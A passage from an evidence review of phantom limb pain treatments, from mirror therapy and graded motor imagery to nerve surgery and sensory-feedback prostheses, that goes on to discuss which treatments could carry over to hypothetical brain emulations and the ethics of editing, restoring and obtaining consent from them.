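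Graded motor imagery adds two stages before mirror therapy. Moseley, in *The Mirror Cure for Phantom Pain*, explains that he devised it because his own patients got no lasting relief from mirrors alone. The patient first looks at pictures of hands or feet and quickly decides whether each is a left or a right. People do this by mentally turning their own limb to match the picture, without noticing it. A few weeks later, the patient starts deliberately imagining the missing limb moving into the pictured position, without tensing any muscles. The stages come in this order because imagining or watching a movement can itself set off pain, and judging pictures is a gentler start.

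The programme takes a lot of practice. Rierola-Fochs, Terradas-Monllor and colleagues (2025), in *Graded Motor Imagery (GRAMI Protocol) for Phantom Limb Pain*, describe a home version that lasts nine weeks, three for each stage. For the first six weeks, patients use a phone app for 20 minutes twice a day, five days a week. The pictures progress from limbs in simple positions to limbs handling everyday objects. An earlier version treated complex regional pain syndrome (CRPS), a severe and lasting limb pain that usually follows an injury. Those patients practised even more, for about ten minutes of every waking hour, according to Moseley (2009) in *Reflections, imagery, and illusions*.

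Virtual reality can replace the mirror. *A novel mixed reality system to manage phantom pain in-home* (Annapureddy, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that copies the image of the intact leg onto the missing one while the patient plays games. But a patient who has lost both legs has no intact leg to copy. Copying also doesn't show whether the patient is trying to move the phantom. Ortiz-Catalan points out that someone could complete a course of mirror therapy while ignoring the missing limb.

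*Treatment of phantom limb pain (PLP) based on augmented reality and gaming* (Ortiz-Catalan, Sander and colleagues, 2014) describes a treatment that uses muscle signals from the stump to control a virtual limb. Electrodes on the skin pick up the muscle contractions that come with phantom movements, and software learns which pattern of activity goes with which movement. Patients see live video of themselves with the virtual limb in place of the missing one, and it moves when they try to move the phantom. They also use phantom movements to play games and match target postures. This training is called phantom motor execution. The virtual limb doesn't have to look human. In *PhantomAR* (2025), eight forearm amputees used a headset that could show either an arm or a tentacle.

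### Trials of mirrors and graded motor imagery

*Mirror Therapy for Phantom Limb Pain* (Chan, Heilman and colleagues, 2007) is the small trial that did most for mirror therapy's reputation. It randomly assigned 22 people who had lost a leg or foot to three groups, and reported results for six in each. One group moved both feet while watching the mirror, another made the same movements with the mirror covered, and the third imagined moving the phantom foot with their eyes closed. Everyone practised for 15 minutes a day for four weeks.

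All six people in the mirror group improved, and their median pain fell from about 30 to 5 out of 100. Pain got worse for three of the six people who used a covered mirror and for four of the six who imagined moving.

Moseley complains that Chan and colleagues didn't report which groups the dropouts came from, or whether the pain scores covered the minutes after practice or the whole week. The trial scores 3 out of 10 on PEDro, a database that rates physiotherapy trials, partly because neither the patients nor the assessors were blinded.

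In the same year, Brodie and colleagues compared a mirror with a covered mirror in 15 amputees with phantom pain. About half of each group reported complete relief after a single session, so the reflection added nothing. The results of the two trials could both be right if a mirror needs weeks to work. A later four-week trial in 15 men who had lost an arm supports this. The O&P EDGE, a trade magazine, reports that average pain fell from 44 to 28 out of 100 in the nine who used a mirror and did not fall in the other six.

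The best-known trial of the full three-stage programme, Moseley's *Graded motor imagery for pathologic pain* (2006), compared it with physiotherapy and ongoing medical care. According to the IASP's summary, *Graded motor imagery for chronic pain*, pain in the 51 patients fell by an average of 23.4 points out of 100 with the programme and 10.5 with the usual treatment, and the gains lasted six months. But most of these patients had CRPS. Limakatso, Cashin and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Graded Motor Imagery and Its Components*, counted only nine amputees among them, and in that group the programme's advantage in everyday function had disappeared by six months.

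Limakatso and colleagues reviewed 11 trials with 373 amputees, nine in ten of whom had lost a leg.

| Comparison | Trials | People | Average difference in pain, out of 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror or covered mirror | 4 | 172 | 4.4 lower with the mirror | 16.0 lower to 7.2 higher |
| Mirror or another treatment | 4 | 146 | 13.1 lower with the mirror | 10.6 to 15.7 lower |
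| Graded motor imagery or routine care, at six weeks | 2 | 30 | 21.3 lower with motor imagery | 11.0 to 31.6 lower |

They treated 10 points as the smallest difference that matters to patients. Mirror therapy exceeded that threshold against other treatments but not against a covered mirror, which is the fairer test because both groups do the same exercises. The covered-mirror estimate is itself shaky because it appears to count all 80 people in Brodie's wider study, although only 15 of them had phantom pain, according to Moseley and colleagues.

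The larger figure for graded motor imagery comes from 30 people who all knew which treatment they were getting. Limakatso and colleagues rated every trial at high risk of bias and the certainty of all three results as very low. *Pharmacological Therapies for Pain Management in Patients With Amputation* (2026) summarises another review, of ten trials of mirror therapy with 450 people, which found a short-term benefit and no evidence about long-term use.

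Rierola-Fochs and colleagues' home trial is newer than either review but has the same weakness. Among the 18 people who did the programme, median pain fell from 5.25 to 3.25 out of 10, and was 3 twelve weeks later. Among the 18 in the comparison group, it stayed at 5 and then fell to 4, so the final difference was only one point. Quality of life, everyday function and depression did not clearly improve. The comparison group received no sham treatment, and a physiotherapist visited the treated group at home before each stage, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra attention.

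### Phantom movement against imagined movement

Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues first tested phantom motor execution as a treatment in a group of patients in 2016. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the 14 participants had been in pain for ten years on average and received 12 sessions. Their pain fell by about half, but the study had no comparison group.

Lendaro, Van der Sluis and colleagues (2024) then ran a much better trial, reported in *Extended reality used in the treatment of phantom limb pain*, with 80 amputees at nine clinics in seven countries. In 15 two-hour sessions, 52 of them used their stump muscles to move a virtual limb. The other 28 used the same equipment but only imagined each movement while the virtual limb moved by itself, and a warning appeared if their muscles contracted. The researchers expected trying to move the phantom limb to work better than imagining the movement.

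The main measure of pain fell by about two thirds in both groups. This was a score from 0 to 45 that adds up how strongly the patient's pain fits 15 descriptions, such as "stabbing" and "fearful". The simpler rating of pain from 0 to 10 fell less, and by six months it had almost returned to its starting level.

| Change from the start of treatment | Phantom movement | Imagined movement |
|---|---|---|
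| Descriptive score, end of treatment | 65% lower | 68% lower |
| Descriptive score, six months later | 42% lower | 45% lower |
| 0 to 10 rating, end of treatment | 44% lower | 31% lower |
| 0 to 10 rating, six months later | 10% lower | 3% higher |

The two measures may differ because the treatment changed what the pain was like more than how strong it was. Before treatment, 71% of participants called their pain tiring or exhausting, compared with 29% of those still taking part at the end. Such a change would be a real benefit, but readers told only that pain fell by two thirds would expect more improvement than patients got.

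Dropouts add to the uncertainty because the headline figures rely on estimates of their missing scores. When Lendaro and colleagues instead carried forward each dropout's last recorded score, the descriptive score fell by 55% with phantom movement and 43% with imagined movement.

### How much is expectation and attention

Both groups in Lendaro's trial improved by similar amounts, so either both treatments work or the improvement came from something they share. Participants spent about 30 hours with a therapist and heard beforehand that earlier studies had proved their treatment effective. In *Investigating Phantom Motor Execution as Treatment of Phantom Limb Pain*, Lendaro (2021) had already concluded from early results that the trial could not rule out influences like these.

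In their 2024 paper, Lendaro and colleagues argue more confidently that a placebo effect is probably minor, since people given a placebo in drug trials for phantom pain typically improve by about 20%, far less than their own participants did. They add that people who used virtual reality at home without a therapist have reported similar improvements. But that evidence comes from back pain, and 30 hours of personal attention could easily have a stronger placebo effect than a dummy pill. The comparison with drug trials also relies on the descriptive score. On the 0 to 10 rating, the imagined-movement group improved by 31%, not far above 20%.

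Some of the improvement might have happened without treatment, because people tend to join trials when their pain is unusually bad, and it often eases afterwards. Measuring this effect would require an untreated group, which Lendaro's trial did not have.

The trials suggest that many amputees get moderate relief while they keep practising. There is little good evidence that the mirror or the virtual limb adds much to the benefit of the exercises, the attention and the expectation of getting better. These treatments are still worth trying, because Lendaro's participants reported no adverse effects and a mirror costs almost nothing.

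### Why the training might work

One explanation is that the training reverses the supposed takeover of the missing limb's area of the brain. *The Efficacy of Therapies for Phantom Limb Pain in Amputees* describes a small study in which arm amputees controlled a virtual hand for two weeks. Their pain fell by 32%, and the brain area for the lips moved about 4.6 mm towards its normal position. But the shift was measured in only five people, and nobody received a comparison treatment. The scans taken before and after amputation make this explanation less likely, since they found no such takeover.

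Ortiz-Catalan proposes that phantom movement reactivates the limb's idle circuits, which separates them from the circuits for pain. He predicted that real phantom movement would relieve pain better than imagined movement because it uses more of those circuits. The 2024 result counts against that prediction, though not decisively, because imagining a movement also uses many of the same brain areas. The result also suggests that engineers needn't decode every stump muscle signal to relieve pain.

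Distraction would explain fast relief, since all these exercises take concentration and Moseley calls distraction the most effective painkiller there is. But it should stop working soon after the exercise ends. In Lendaro's trial, the descriptive scores were still well below their starting point six months later, which distraction can't easily explain. The 0 to 10 ratings, however, were not well below theirs.

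Chan and colleagues favoured the explanation that the mirror resolves a conflict between sight and the sense of position, since the patient feels a foot but sees that it isn't there. Moseley describes a one-legged driver who once gave him a lift and seemed to relieve his pain in the same way. When his missing foot hurt, he put his artificial leg exactly where he felt the real one to be and drove a screwdriver into the painful spot. The pain stopped as long as he could see the screwdriver go in.

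Some phantoms stay frozen in the position the limb had before amputation. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the limb move might overwrite the brain's memory of that position.

Some results don't fit the conflict explanation. If seeing an empty space causes the pain, closing the eyes should help, but most people who imagined moving with their eyes closed got worse. Relief should also come as soon as the conflict ends. Moseley argues that if it builds up over weeks instead, removing the conflict probably isn't the main cause of the relief. In Brodie's trial, about half of the covered-mirror group lost their pain without seeing a reflection.

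What the patient sees may still matter in some other way. People who imagined moving did badly in Chan's trial and well in Lendaro's. Unlike Chan's participants, Lendaro's watched a limb carry out the movement, but they also had far more help from therapists, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

### Whether mismatch itself causes pain

Harris proposed that a mismatch between intended movement and feedback causes pain. If so, a crude simulated body might cause pain, because its movements and sensations would often differ from what the emulation intended. Harris thought a disordered body map could also produce a false signal of mismatch, even in someone with all their limbs.

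In 2005 Candida McCabe and colleagues tried to produce the effect in 41 healthy volunteers. Each volunteer moved both arms or both legs, sometimes together and sometimes in opposite directions, with one limb hidden behind a mirror. When the limbs moved in opposite directions, the reflection made the hidden limb appear to move one way while the volunteer felt it move the other. For comparison, the volunteers repeated the movements with a whiteboard in place of the mirror.

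Twenty-seven of the 41 participants reported at least one odd sensation at some stage, most often when the mismatch was greatest. These sensations included numbness, pins and needles, aching and, in some people, definite pain. McCabe and colleagues concluded that mismatch can cause pain in some healthy people and suggested that a long-lasting mismatch might cause lasting symptoms in vulnerable people.

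The two-thirds figure includes every kind of odd sensation, even those that people felt when their movements matched what they saw. Asking volunteers about new sensations may also encourage them to notice some. In 2006 Moseley and others disturbed healthy people's sense of limb position, which made the limb feel peculiar, foreign or swollen but did not make it hurt. In 2014 Benedict Wand and colleagues found that moving with mismatched feedback did not make healthy people more sensitive to pain either.

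People who already have chronic pain may react more strongly. McCabe's group found that people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, reported odd sensations during mismatched movement more often than healthy people did. Moseley, Gallace and Spence cite a report that watching the mirror image of a healthy limb can cause pain in the affected one, though a later study found that this was uncommon in people with nerve pain.

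If a copy of a healthy person had a simulated hand that responded late or moved the wrong way, the copy would therefore most likely feel that the hand was strange or not its own. A copy of someone already in pain might be at more risk of pain. But these experiments were all brief, and an emulation could live with the same mismatch for years.

Ian Waterman has lived for decades without a sense of limb position and isn't known to have chronic pain, which is some reassurance about the longer term. But his limbs usually move as he intends, and he can see that they do. A simulated body that gave its owner false sensations would be a different problem, and nobody has studied a person who lived with one for long.

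## Nerve surgery and prostheses that restore feeling

Mirrors and virtual limbs change what an amputee sees, but not what the cut nerves send to the brain. Surgeons can try to calm those nerves by giving them a muscle to grow into, and engineers can supply artificial touch through electrodes. If calming the nerves relieves phantom pain, the pain probably depends on those nerves. Relief from artificial touch would be the closest human evidence that operators could ease an emulation's pain by supplying missing signals.

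### Giving a cut nerve a new target

In targeted muscle reinnervation, the surgeon joins a cut nerve to a small motor nerve that leads into a nearby muscle. The surgeon uses an electrical stimulator to find a motor branch whose muscle has no function after the amputation, cuts that branch, and sews the amputated nerve to it under magnification, according to *Interventional procedure overview of targeted muscle reinnervation for managing limb amputation pain* (2025), a review by NICE, which advises the health service in England.

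To make a regenerative peripheral nerve interface, the surgeon takes a small piece of muscle from elsewhere in the limb and implants the nerve end in it. Gabriyanchik, Pirogov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prophylactic Regenerative Peripheral Nerve Interfaces for Prevention of Postamputation Pain* that blood vessels and nerve fibres then grow into the graft. The procedure doesn't need a spare motor nerve, and surgeons can use it on almost any nerve, including small sensory ones.

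Both operations give regrowing fibres somewhere to go when they would otherwise form a neuroma. Fibres that connect with a muscle should stop sprouting, which leaves a smaller tangle to fire. In rats with a cut leg nerve, *Targeted muscle reinnervation attenuates neuropathic pain and neuroma development* found that this procedure reduced both the pain and the growth of neuromas.

The explanation fits motor fibres best. A cut nerve also contains many sensory fibres, including those that signal damage, and it is less clear what these would connect to in a muscle. Neither operation touches the dorsal root ganglion, where Vaso and colleagues think most phantom pain starts. But a sensory fibre and its cell body in the ganglion are parts of the same cell, so giving the fibre a new target might calm both.

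Surgeons developed muscle reinnervation so that amputees could control a prosthesis with the nerves that once moved the limb, and discovered by accident that it also relieved pain. *Surgical Approaches for Prevention of Neuroma at Time of Peripheral Nerve Injury* describes 26 patients who had the operation to control a prosthesis. Fifteen had neuroma pain beforehand, and 93% of them lost it completely. None of the other 11 developed it. Phantom pain is harder to treat than this neuroma pain, which comes from the stump.

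### Surgery for pain that has already developed

*Targeted Muscle Reinnervation Treats Neuroma and Phantom Pain in Major Limb Amputees* (Dumanian, Potter and colleagues, 2019) reports the main randomised trial, which compared muscle reinnervation with the standard operation, in which the surgeon cuts out the neuroma and buries the nerve end in muscle. The 28 participants had chronic pain, and most had lost a leg in an accident at least five years earlier. They rated their worst pain from 0 to 10.

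| Type of pain | Muscle reinnervation, before and at one year | Standard operation, before and at one year | Extra improvement with reinnervation (adjusted confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom pain | 5.8, then 2.6 | 3.9, then 4.1 | 3.4 (−0.1 to 6.9) |
| Residual limb pain | 6.6, then 3.7 | 6.9, then 6.0 | 1.9 (−0.5 to 4.4) |

An improvement of 3.4 points would matter a great deal to patients, but the confidence interval just includes zero. A second analysis, which used the repeated measurements, gave 3.5 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The bigger problem is that the groups started with different levels of phantom pain. People who start with worse pain have more room to improve, and unusually high scores tend to fall anyway. At one year, the two groups were only 1.5 points apart.

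Residual limb pain is the fairer comparison because the groups started with almost the same amount of it, but the benefit there was smaller and could be due to chance. How much this pain interfered with daily life also fell by about the same amount after both operations.

The researchers had planned to recruit 200 people. According to NICE, only two of seven hospitals were ready in time, and many candidates had already had the standard operation. Others heard about that operation from fellow patients online and refused to be assigned to an operation at random. The trial stopped early without a formal stopping rule, so its estimates are less reliable than those of a completed trial.

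Most other studies of established pain lack a comparison group. One British series followed 36 people who had lost a limb an average of 11 years earlier. A year after surgery, phantom pain had fallen by 4.4 points in arm amputees and 2.6 points in leg amputees, although it got worse in the arm amputees for the first few months. After 12 of the 29 leg operations, another neuroma began to hurt, usually within weeks, apparently because the treated one had masked it.

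Some patients have the operation again because their pain returns. *Revision targeted muscle reinnervation for management of neuropathic pain* (2026) found that a second operation seemed to help less when the pain was centralised, meaning that the spinal cord or brain was helping to maintain it. The group was small, but the result is consistent with surgery removing only the part of the pain that depends on the nerve.

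### Surgery at the time of the amputation

Surgeons increasingly do these operations during the amputation itself, to prevent pain. The evidence looks impressive at first. Chang and colleagues compared muscle reinnervation with cutting the nerves and burying them in muscle, first in 200 below-knee amputations and later in 99 people with amputations through or above the knee. Gabriyanchik and colleagues pooled three studies of nerve interfaces.

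| Study | Phantom pain, new operation | Phantom pain, usual care | Residual limb pain, new operation | Residual limb pain, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang, below the knee | 19% | 47% | 14% | 57% |
| Chang, through or above the knee | 20% | 43% | 27% | 45% |
| Gabriyanchik and colleagues | 32% | 67% | not pooled | not pooled |

None of these studies assigned patients at random. In the below-knee study, the usual-care group had been followed for about twice as long, so those patients had more time to develop pain. *Preemptive Treatment of Phantom and Residual Limb Pain with Targeted Muscle Reinnervation* (2019) found roughly three times higher odds of milder phantom pain with muscle reinnervation, but it compared 51 surgical patients with 438 amputees from the general population. A smaller study of below-knee amputations found no difference in overall pain six weeks after surgery,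 which may have been too early to see one.

In Gabriyanchik and colleagues' review, none of the 97 patients with a nerve interface developed a symptomatic neuroma, compared with 20 of the 99 who had usual care. Yet about a third of the interface patients still had phantom pain, so painful neuromas can't be the only cause. The remaining pain could start in nerve ends that cause no pain in the stump, or in the ganglia, the spinal cord or the brain.

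Gabriyanchik and colleagues suggest that early surgery works partly by stopping pain signals from reorganising the cortex. That seems unlikely, because Schone and colleagues found that the cortex's map of the hand stayed stable after amputation, with or without nerve surgery.

The operations also have drawbacks. Muscle reinnervation adds roughly 30 to 90 minutes to an amputation. At the American centre that pioneered the procedure, Ramsey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of TMR Utilization*, found that 27% of people who had it during their amputation later needed another operation on the limb, compared with 16% of those who had it afterwards. The difference came from operations for wound and soft-tissue problems rather than nerve problems. The amputation itself probably explains some of the difference, since a fresh stump is more likely to heal badly than an old one.

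Two better trials are under way, and both should finish in 2028. Tendijck, van Schaik and colleagues (2025), in *Prevention of postamputation pain with targeted muscle reinnervation (PreventPAP trial)*, plan to randomise 203 people who are losing a leg to vascular disease. Where reinnervation needs an extra incision, the comparison group will get a sham one. About a year after surgery, participants will rate phantom pain and residual limb pain separately every day for 30 days. Pettersen, Sassu and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical treatments for postamputation pain*, describe a double-blind trial that will compare three treatments in 110 amputees who already have residual limb pain: muscle reinnervation, nerve interfaces and moving the neuroma elsewhere. For now, NICE allows muscle reinnervation as a treatment if hospitals monitor the results, but allows it as prevention only within research.

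### Feeling the missing limb again

Moving a nerve can also restore some feeling. *Reduction of Phantom Limb Pain and Improved Proprioception* mentions arm amputees who could feel the missing hand on the chest after surgeons redirected the hand's nerves to the chest muscles. It then describes four leg amputees whose surgeons rerouted sensory nerves to restore feeling. Their phantom pain decreased, but the study had no comparison group.

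Other researchers have tried to get a similar benefit without surgery. In 2001 Herta Flor's group fixed eight electrodes to the stump of each of five arm amputees and gave them strong but painless electrical pulses. For 90 minutes a day on ten days, the amputees practised telling which electrode had fired or how rapid the pulses were. Their phantom pain fell much more than that of five others who had only medical treatment. With five people in each group, one or two unusual patients could have produced much of the difference. The trained group also got about 15 hours of attention, which could itself have reduced their pain.

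In *Leg Prosthesis With Somatosensory Feedback Reduces Phantom Limb Pain and Increases Functionality*, Dietrich, Nehrdich and colleagues (2018) linked such pulses to walking. They put electrodes on the thighs of 14 people who had lost a lower leg and delivered a pulse whenever the prosthetic foot or toes touched the ground. The participants trained for two weeks, which *Sensory feedback for gait in transtibial amputees* describes as two two-hour sessions a day on ten days. Their phantom pain fell, and they used the prosthesis better. But all 14 had the feedback, so the study can't show how much 40 hours of supervised walking would have helped without it. The signal went to the thigh rather than the missing foot, so if the feedback relieved the pain, it did so without restoring the original sensation.

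Implanted electrodes can come closer to that sensation. In 2019 Francesco Petrini and colleagues reported placing electrodes inside the remaining part of the tibial nerve in two people who had lost a leg above the knee. That nerve once served the sole of the foot. *Phantom Sensations Influenced by Global and Local Modifications of the Prosthetic Socket* describes how sensors measured pressure under the prosthetic sole and the angle of the knee, and the electrodes passed this information to the nerve. Both participants walked faster with the stimulation on than off. *Haptic Feedback Systems for Lower-Limb Prosthetic Applications* reports that their phantom pain also fell, but the cause can't be established from two people who had an operation in the hope of relief.

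Placing electrodes beside the spinal cord avoids surgery on the nerves. *Sensory restoration by epidural stimulation of the lateral spinal cord* tested this in four arm amputees for up to 29 days. All four felt the stimulation in the missing arm and hand, and the locations stayed consistent. Some sensations resembled touch or pressure, but many were more like pins and needles.

A team at the University of Pittsburgh reported in 2023 that it had done the same for the missing foot in three people with below-knee amputations. A pressure-sensitive insole adjusted the stimulation as they moved. Phantom pain fell by nearly 70% on average while the electrodes were in place. This study also had no comparison group. It is particularly hard to tell whether the restored feeling reduced the pain, because doctors already use spinal cord stimulation to treat pain in people with intact limbs.

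These studies show that people can feel a missing limb through artificial signals, even when disease had damaged the nerves before the amputation, as in two of the Pittsburgh participants. They are much weaker evidence that the feeling relieves pain. *Neural Interfaces for Bidirectional Sensory Restoration in Limb Prostheses*, a review from September 2026, finds that research has not yet established consistent long-term improvements in quality of life.

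### Why artificial feeling might relieve pain

The relief might come simply from having more signals, which could keep sensory neurons from becoming overexcitable or inhibit pain signals in the spinal cord. But a 2008 experiment by Lorimer Moseley and colleagues suggests that signals alone are sometimes not enough. Thirteen people with complex regional pain syndrome had their skin touched with probes of different sizes. Their pain eased when they had to judge the probe's location and size, but not when they were touched without having to judge anything. They still had the painful limb, so amputees might respond differently.

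Matching the signals to movement might also help, as Harris's mismatch theory predicts. But Flor's patients improved even though their pulses did not match any movement. If that result holds up, some relief is possible without a match, though a match could still add to it.

Using a prosthesis might matter more for phantom pain than feeling through it. *Plasticity in the Visual System is Associated with Prosthesis Use* describes nine people with a Sauerbruch prosthesis, an artificial hand that the wearer works with the stump muscles, and 12 with a purely cosmetic one. The Sauerbruch hand has no electronic feedback, yet phantom pain had decreased in its wearers. It had not decreased in the others, four of whom said it had got worse. But nobody assigned the prostheses at random, and people in less pain may find it easier to use a working hand.

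Attention is the hardest explanation to rule out, because all these treatments make people concentrate on the limb or the stump. An experiment could separate the four explanations by giving every participant the same prosthesis and electrodes and varying one thing at a time.

| Group | Signals | Match to movement | Use of the limb | Task that requires attention to the signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
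| A. Walks with live feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| B. Walks with a recording of someone else's feedback | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C. Walks with the electrodes off | No | No | Yes | No |
| D. Sits with the same recording | Yes | No | No | No |
| E. Sits with the recording and names the electrode that fired | Yes | No | No | Yes |

If group A did better than group B, the match would matter. Better results in B than in C would suggest that the signals helped, better results in B than in D that using the limb helped, and better results in E than in D that attention helped. People in group C would notice that they felt nothing, so their expectations might differ from those of people in groups A and B, who could all believe they had the real treatment. Participants who walk would need a harness, because false signals from a foot could make them fall.

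The main obstacle is sample size. Tendijck and colleagues calculated that they need 76 people per group to reliably detect a two-point difference. Five such groups would require 380 people, and Dietrich's study had 14.

For an emulation, the comparison between A and B matters most. If a recording relieved pain as well as live feedback did, operators could supply one with little computation from the moment the emulation started. If only live feedback worked, they would need a simulated body that responds correctly to each movement.

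## Which treatments could be carried over to an emulation

A digital procedure is the counterpart of a medical treatment if it acts on the same cause of the pain. A programmer could match Vaso and colleagues' lidocaine injection by stopping the simulated ganglion from firing. The emulation would see no needle, but the change would act on the simulated versions of the cells that lidocaine acts on in a patient. Showing the emulation a virtual syringe going into its back would look like the injection but produce at most a placebo effect.

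A treatment could carry over to an emulation only if the emulation contains the cause of the pain and the treatment changes that cause. This test applies to treatments a distinction from Zanichelli and colleagues, between emulating a brain and merely matching its outputs. Most of the answers are conditional, because researchers often don't know which cause a treatment acts on in patients. All of them are inferences from people, animals and simple networks, because nobody has treated an emulation.

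### Counterparts of existing treatments

A virtual limb that the emulation can see, and that moves when it tries to move, could stand in for the mirror used with patients. This should help if seeing the movement relieves patients' pain, but that is doubtful because covered mirrors did almost as well in trials. Operators would therefore have to supply the exercises and attention too. A virtual limb that didn't move would be more like a cosmetic hand, which brought its wearers no relief. Motor imagery carries over almost unchanged, since imagining a movement doesn't require a limb, but the emulation would need some way to receive instructions.

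In an emulation, a program could replace the feedback prosthesis by supplying touch and position signals as the virtual limb moves. Dietrich and colleagues had to deliver their pulses to the thigh, but a program could use the pathway that once served the foot. This should relieve pain caused by missing input. In patients, however, artificial touch might work by competing with signals from the injured nerve. A copy of the brain alone has no such nerve, so artificial touch might not relieve any pain that remained.

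Nerve surgery could be carried over to an emulation only if the engineers copied the damaged nerve endings. If they copied the whole body of the man with the electric zapper, they could join his cut nerve fibres to a simulated muscle, connect them to a simulated foot, or reset them to a healthy firing rate.

In an emulation, the equivalent of a nerve block would be silencing an input, which would relieve pain only if the pain depends on that input. Kikkert and colleagues note that it is difficult to block all the finest fibres in a real nerve, but software could silence exactly the fibres its operators chose. However, losing input can itself produce phantoms, and the patient in *Development of Phantom Limb Pain after Femoral Nerve Block* began to feel pain after a block. Returning an overactive input to its healthy resting rate would probably be safer than silencing it.

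### Treatments that only software allows

Correcting a blood value, such as carbon dioxide for air hunger or salt for thirst, is the simplest of these treatments. It works only for feelings that come from sensors responding to that value, so it would not relieve a burning phantom foot. If the new value suited the donor and the change was gradual, the correction would alter the person no more than drinking water does.

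Operators could also return an emulation to a state they saved before the pain began, but they would have to change whatever caused the pain, or it would come back. For example, an emulation that began to feel burning in its hand after a month without touch would need touch signals once it was restored. An emulation of an amputee who was already prone to the pain when scanned would have no earlier state to return to.

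Restoring an emulation from an earlier save would erase its memories since that save. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines conscious AI neighbours who back themselves up once a year, and argues that death and being the same person would become matters of degree for them. Losing an hour would be like forgetting part of an evening, but losing ten years would be closer to dying. An emulation running at a hundred times normal speed could lose up to 100 days of its life even if it were saved every 24 hours.

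Restoring a saved state also doesn't undo the suffering, and it leaves nobody who remembers it, so careless operators could hurt an emulation repeatedly without it ever finding out. Instead of deleting the version that suffered, operators could pause it and wake it once they had a remedy, but then two people would have a claim to the same life.

Sandberg told Live Science that emulated animals might need virtual painkillers. Simulating an opioid would work only if the model included opioid receptors and their effects on each cell, which current brain models largely omit. Operators could instead imitate what the drug does to brain activity. *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (2024) reports that morphine selectively affects a group of cells in the mouse anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in how unpleasant pain feels. Reducing the activity of the matching cells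 in an emulation would be a counterpart of morphine if those cells have the same function in people.

The effect would depend on exactly which cells the operators turned down. In *GABAergic cell transplants in the anterior cingulate cortex reduce neuropathic pain aversiveness*, Juarez-Salinas, Braz and colleagues (2019) transplanted inhibitory cells into mice with nerve pain from chemotherapy. Mice without transplants preferred the place where they had received a painkiller. Transplants in the front part of the cingulate cortex removed this preference, which suggests that the mice were no longer in ongoing pain. When the transplants spread to the back part as well, the pain still seemed to bother the mice. So operators couldn't assume that more inhibition would bring more relief.

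The most drastic option is to weaken the connections that store the pain. *ZIPping to pain relief* describes an experiment in which researchers injured a nerve in mice and then gave them ZIP, a drug that can reverse the strengthening of connections between neurons. Given in the cingulate cortex, ZIP made the mice less sensitive to touch and seemed to relieve their spontaneous pain, but given in the spinal cord, it had no effect. This is encouraging for an emulation of the brain alone, which would include the cingulate cortex.

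But *How to erase memory traces of pain and fear* notes that the enzyme blocked by ZIP also helps to maintain other memories, including fears. A drug spreads through a whole region, whereas software could weaken individual connections. Operators would still have to know which connections to weaken, and those that store a pain may also store something the person values. They could test the change on a second copy first, but that could harm the copy.

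### Stopping the complaints without stopping the pain

An edit that damaged the emulation's ability to speak or move would stop its complaints whether or not it was still in pain. Surgical patients face a similar danger when a drug paralyses their muscles but the anaesthetic fails to keep them unconscious. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) cites a large British study that found accidental awareness in about 1 in 8,000 patients who received such a drug and 1 in 136,000 who didn't. Only the paralysed patients suffered psychological trauma. They felt entombed, and found the paralysis more distressing than any pain.

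Asking patients afterwards misses most of these episodes, because few people remember them. *General Anesthesia* describes a better method, in which doctors use a cuff to keep the paralyzing drug out of one forearm, so that a conscious patient can squeeze a hand when asked. Researchers used a cuff the same way in one of the air hunger experiments. One study found signs of awareness in about 5% of patients just after doctors inserted the breathing tube.

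An emulation being treated for pain should have at least one means of reporting it that the treatment can't affect, and operators should ask about the pain during treatment. They should also check that activity has fallen in the circuits that make pain unpleasant. If activity has fallen only in the speech circuits, they have probably silenced the emulation without relieving its pain.

### Consent

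An operator who can weaken connections to relieve an emulation's pain can also do so to make it obedient. Chomanski imagines a person with a hidden implant that lets someone else change their moods, intelligence and personality at the press of a button. He argues that whether it is acceptable to create a person in that position depends on how likely others are to abuse the power.

On Chomanski's account, people are less vulnerable when several independent parties can supply what they need and nobody is free to withhold it at will. To apply this, one could let the emulation control its own dose of a simulated painkiller and require an independent person to approve any permanent edit.

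The donor could agree to treatment before the scan, but would not know what the emulation would feel. The emulation would know, but if it were in agony, it might agree to anything. It would be better to give it a temporary painkiller first, provided it could still think clearly, and then ask it about permanent changes.

### An example with a crude body

Suppose a copy of a healthy woman has a crude body (case B). After three weeks, she says she can't get enough air and that her hands burn. These complaints probably have different causes. To treat the air hunger, her operators should first correct her carbon dioxide level, then add signals from simulated lungs if that isn't enough.

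The burning in her hands is harder to treat. She has no injured nerves, so nerve surgery has no counterpart. The touch program might be sending signals that hurt, or her brain might be reacting to too little input. The operators could test this by turning off the touch signals for a minute. If the burning stopped, it would depend on those signals, and they should correct the program. If it continued, her brain would probably be producing it, and better touch signals might relieve it over days or weeks. The operators should increase the signals gradually, because her neurons may have become more sensitive.

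Added sensation can be unwelcome. *The experience of sensorimotor integration of a lower limb sensory neuroprosthesis* describes a man with electrodes on his nerves who found some of the artificial sensations unpleasant. Sensations he readily noticed seemed to make it harder for the prosthesis to feel like part of his body.

If nothing else worked, the operators could restore her to her state on the first day and give her better touch input from the start. This would have a good chance of working because her donor had no pain, but she would lose three weeks of memories.

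### A copied amputee with a whole body

If engineers copied only an amputee's brain and built a healthy body for it (case C), the result would depend on what had caused the donor's pain.

| Cause of the donor's pain | Before the copy gets a body | After it gets a body |
|---|---|---|
| Injured nerve or ganglion | The original pain stops | It stays away |
| Brain's reaction to missing input | Pain continues and may spread | Pain may fade as signals return |
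| Lasting brain changes that need no trigger | Pain continues | Pain continues in a healthy limb |
| Lasting brain changes that limb signals trigger | Little or no pain | Pain may return when something touches the limb |

Hand transplants are the closest human evidence. *Cortical Organization in Allogeneic Hand Transplants or Heterotopic Hand Replants* (Frey, 2014) reports that researchers asked their transplant recipients about phantom pain, and all said it had gone or nearly gone. Some had felt relief almost at once and others over the first year. But the researchers asked only after the operation and had no comparison group.

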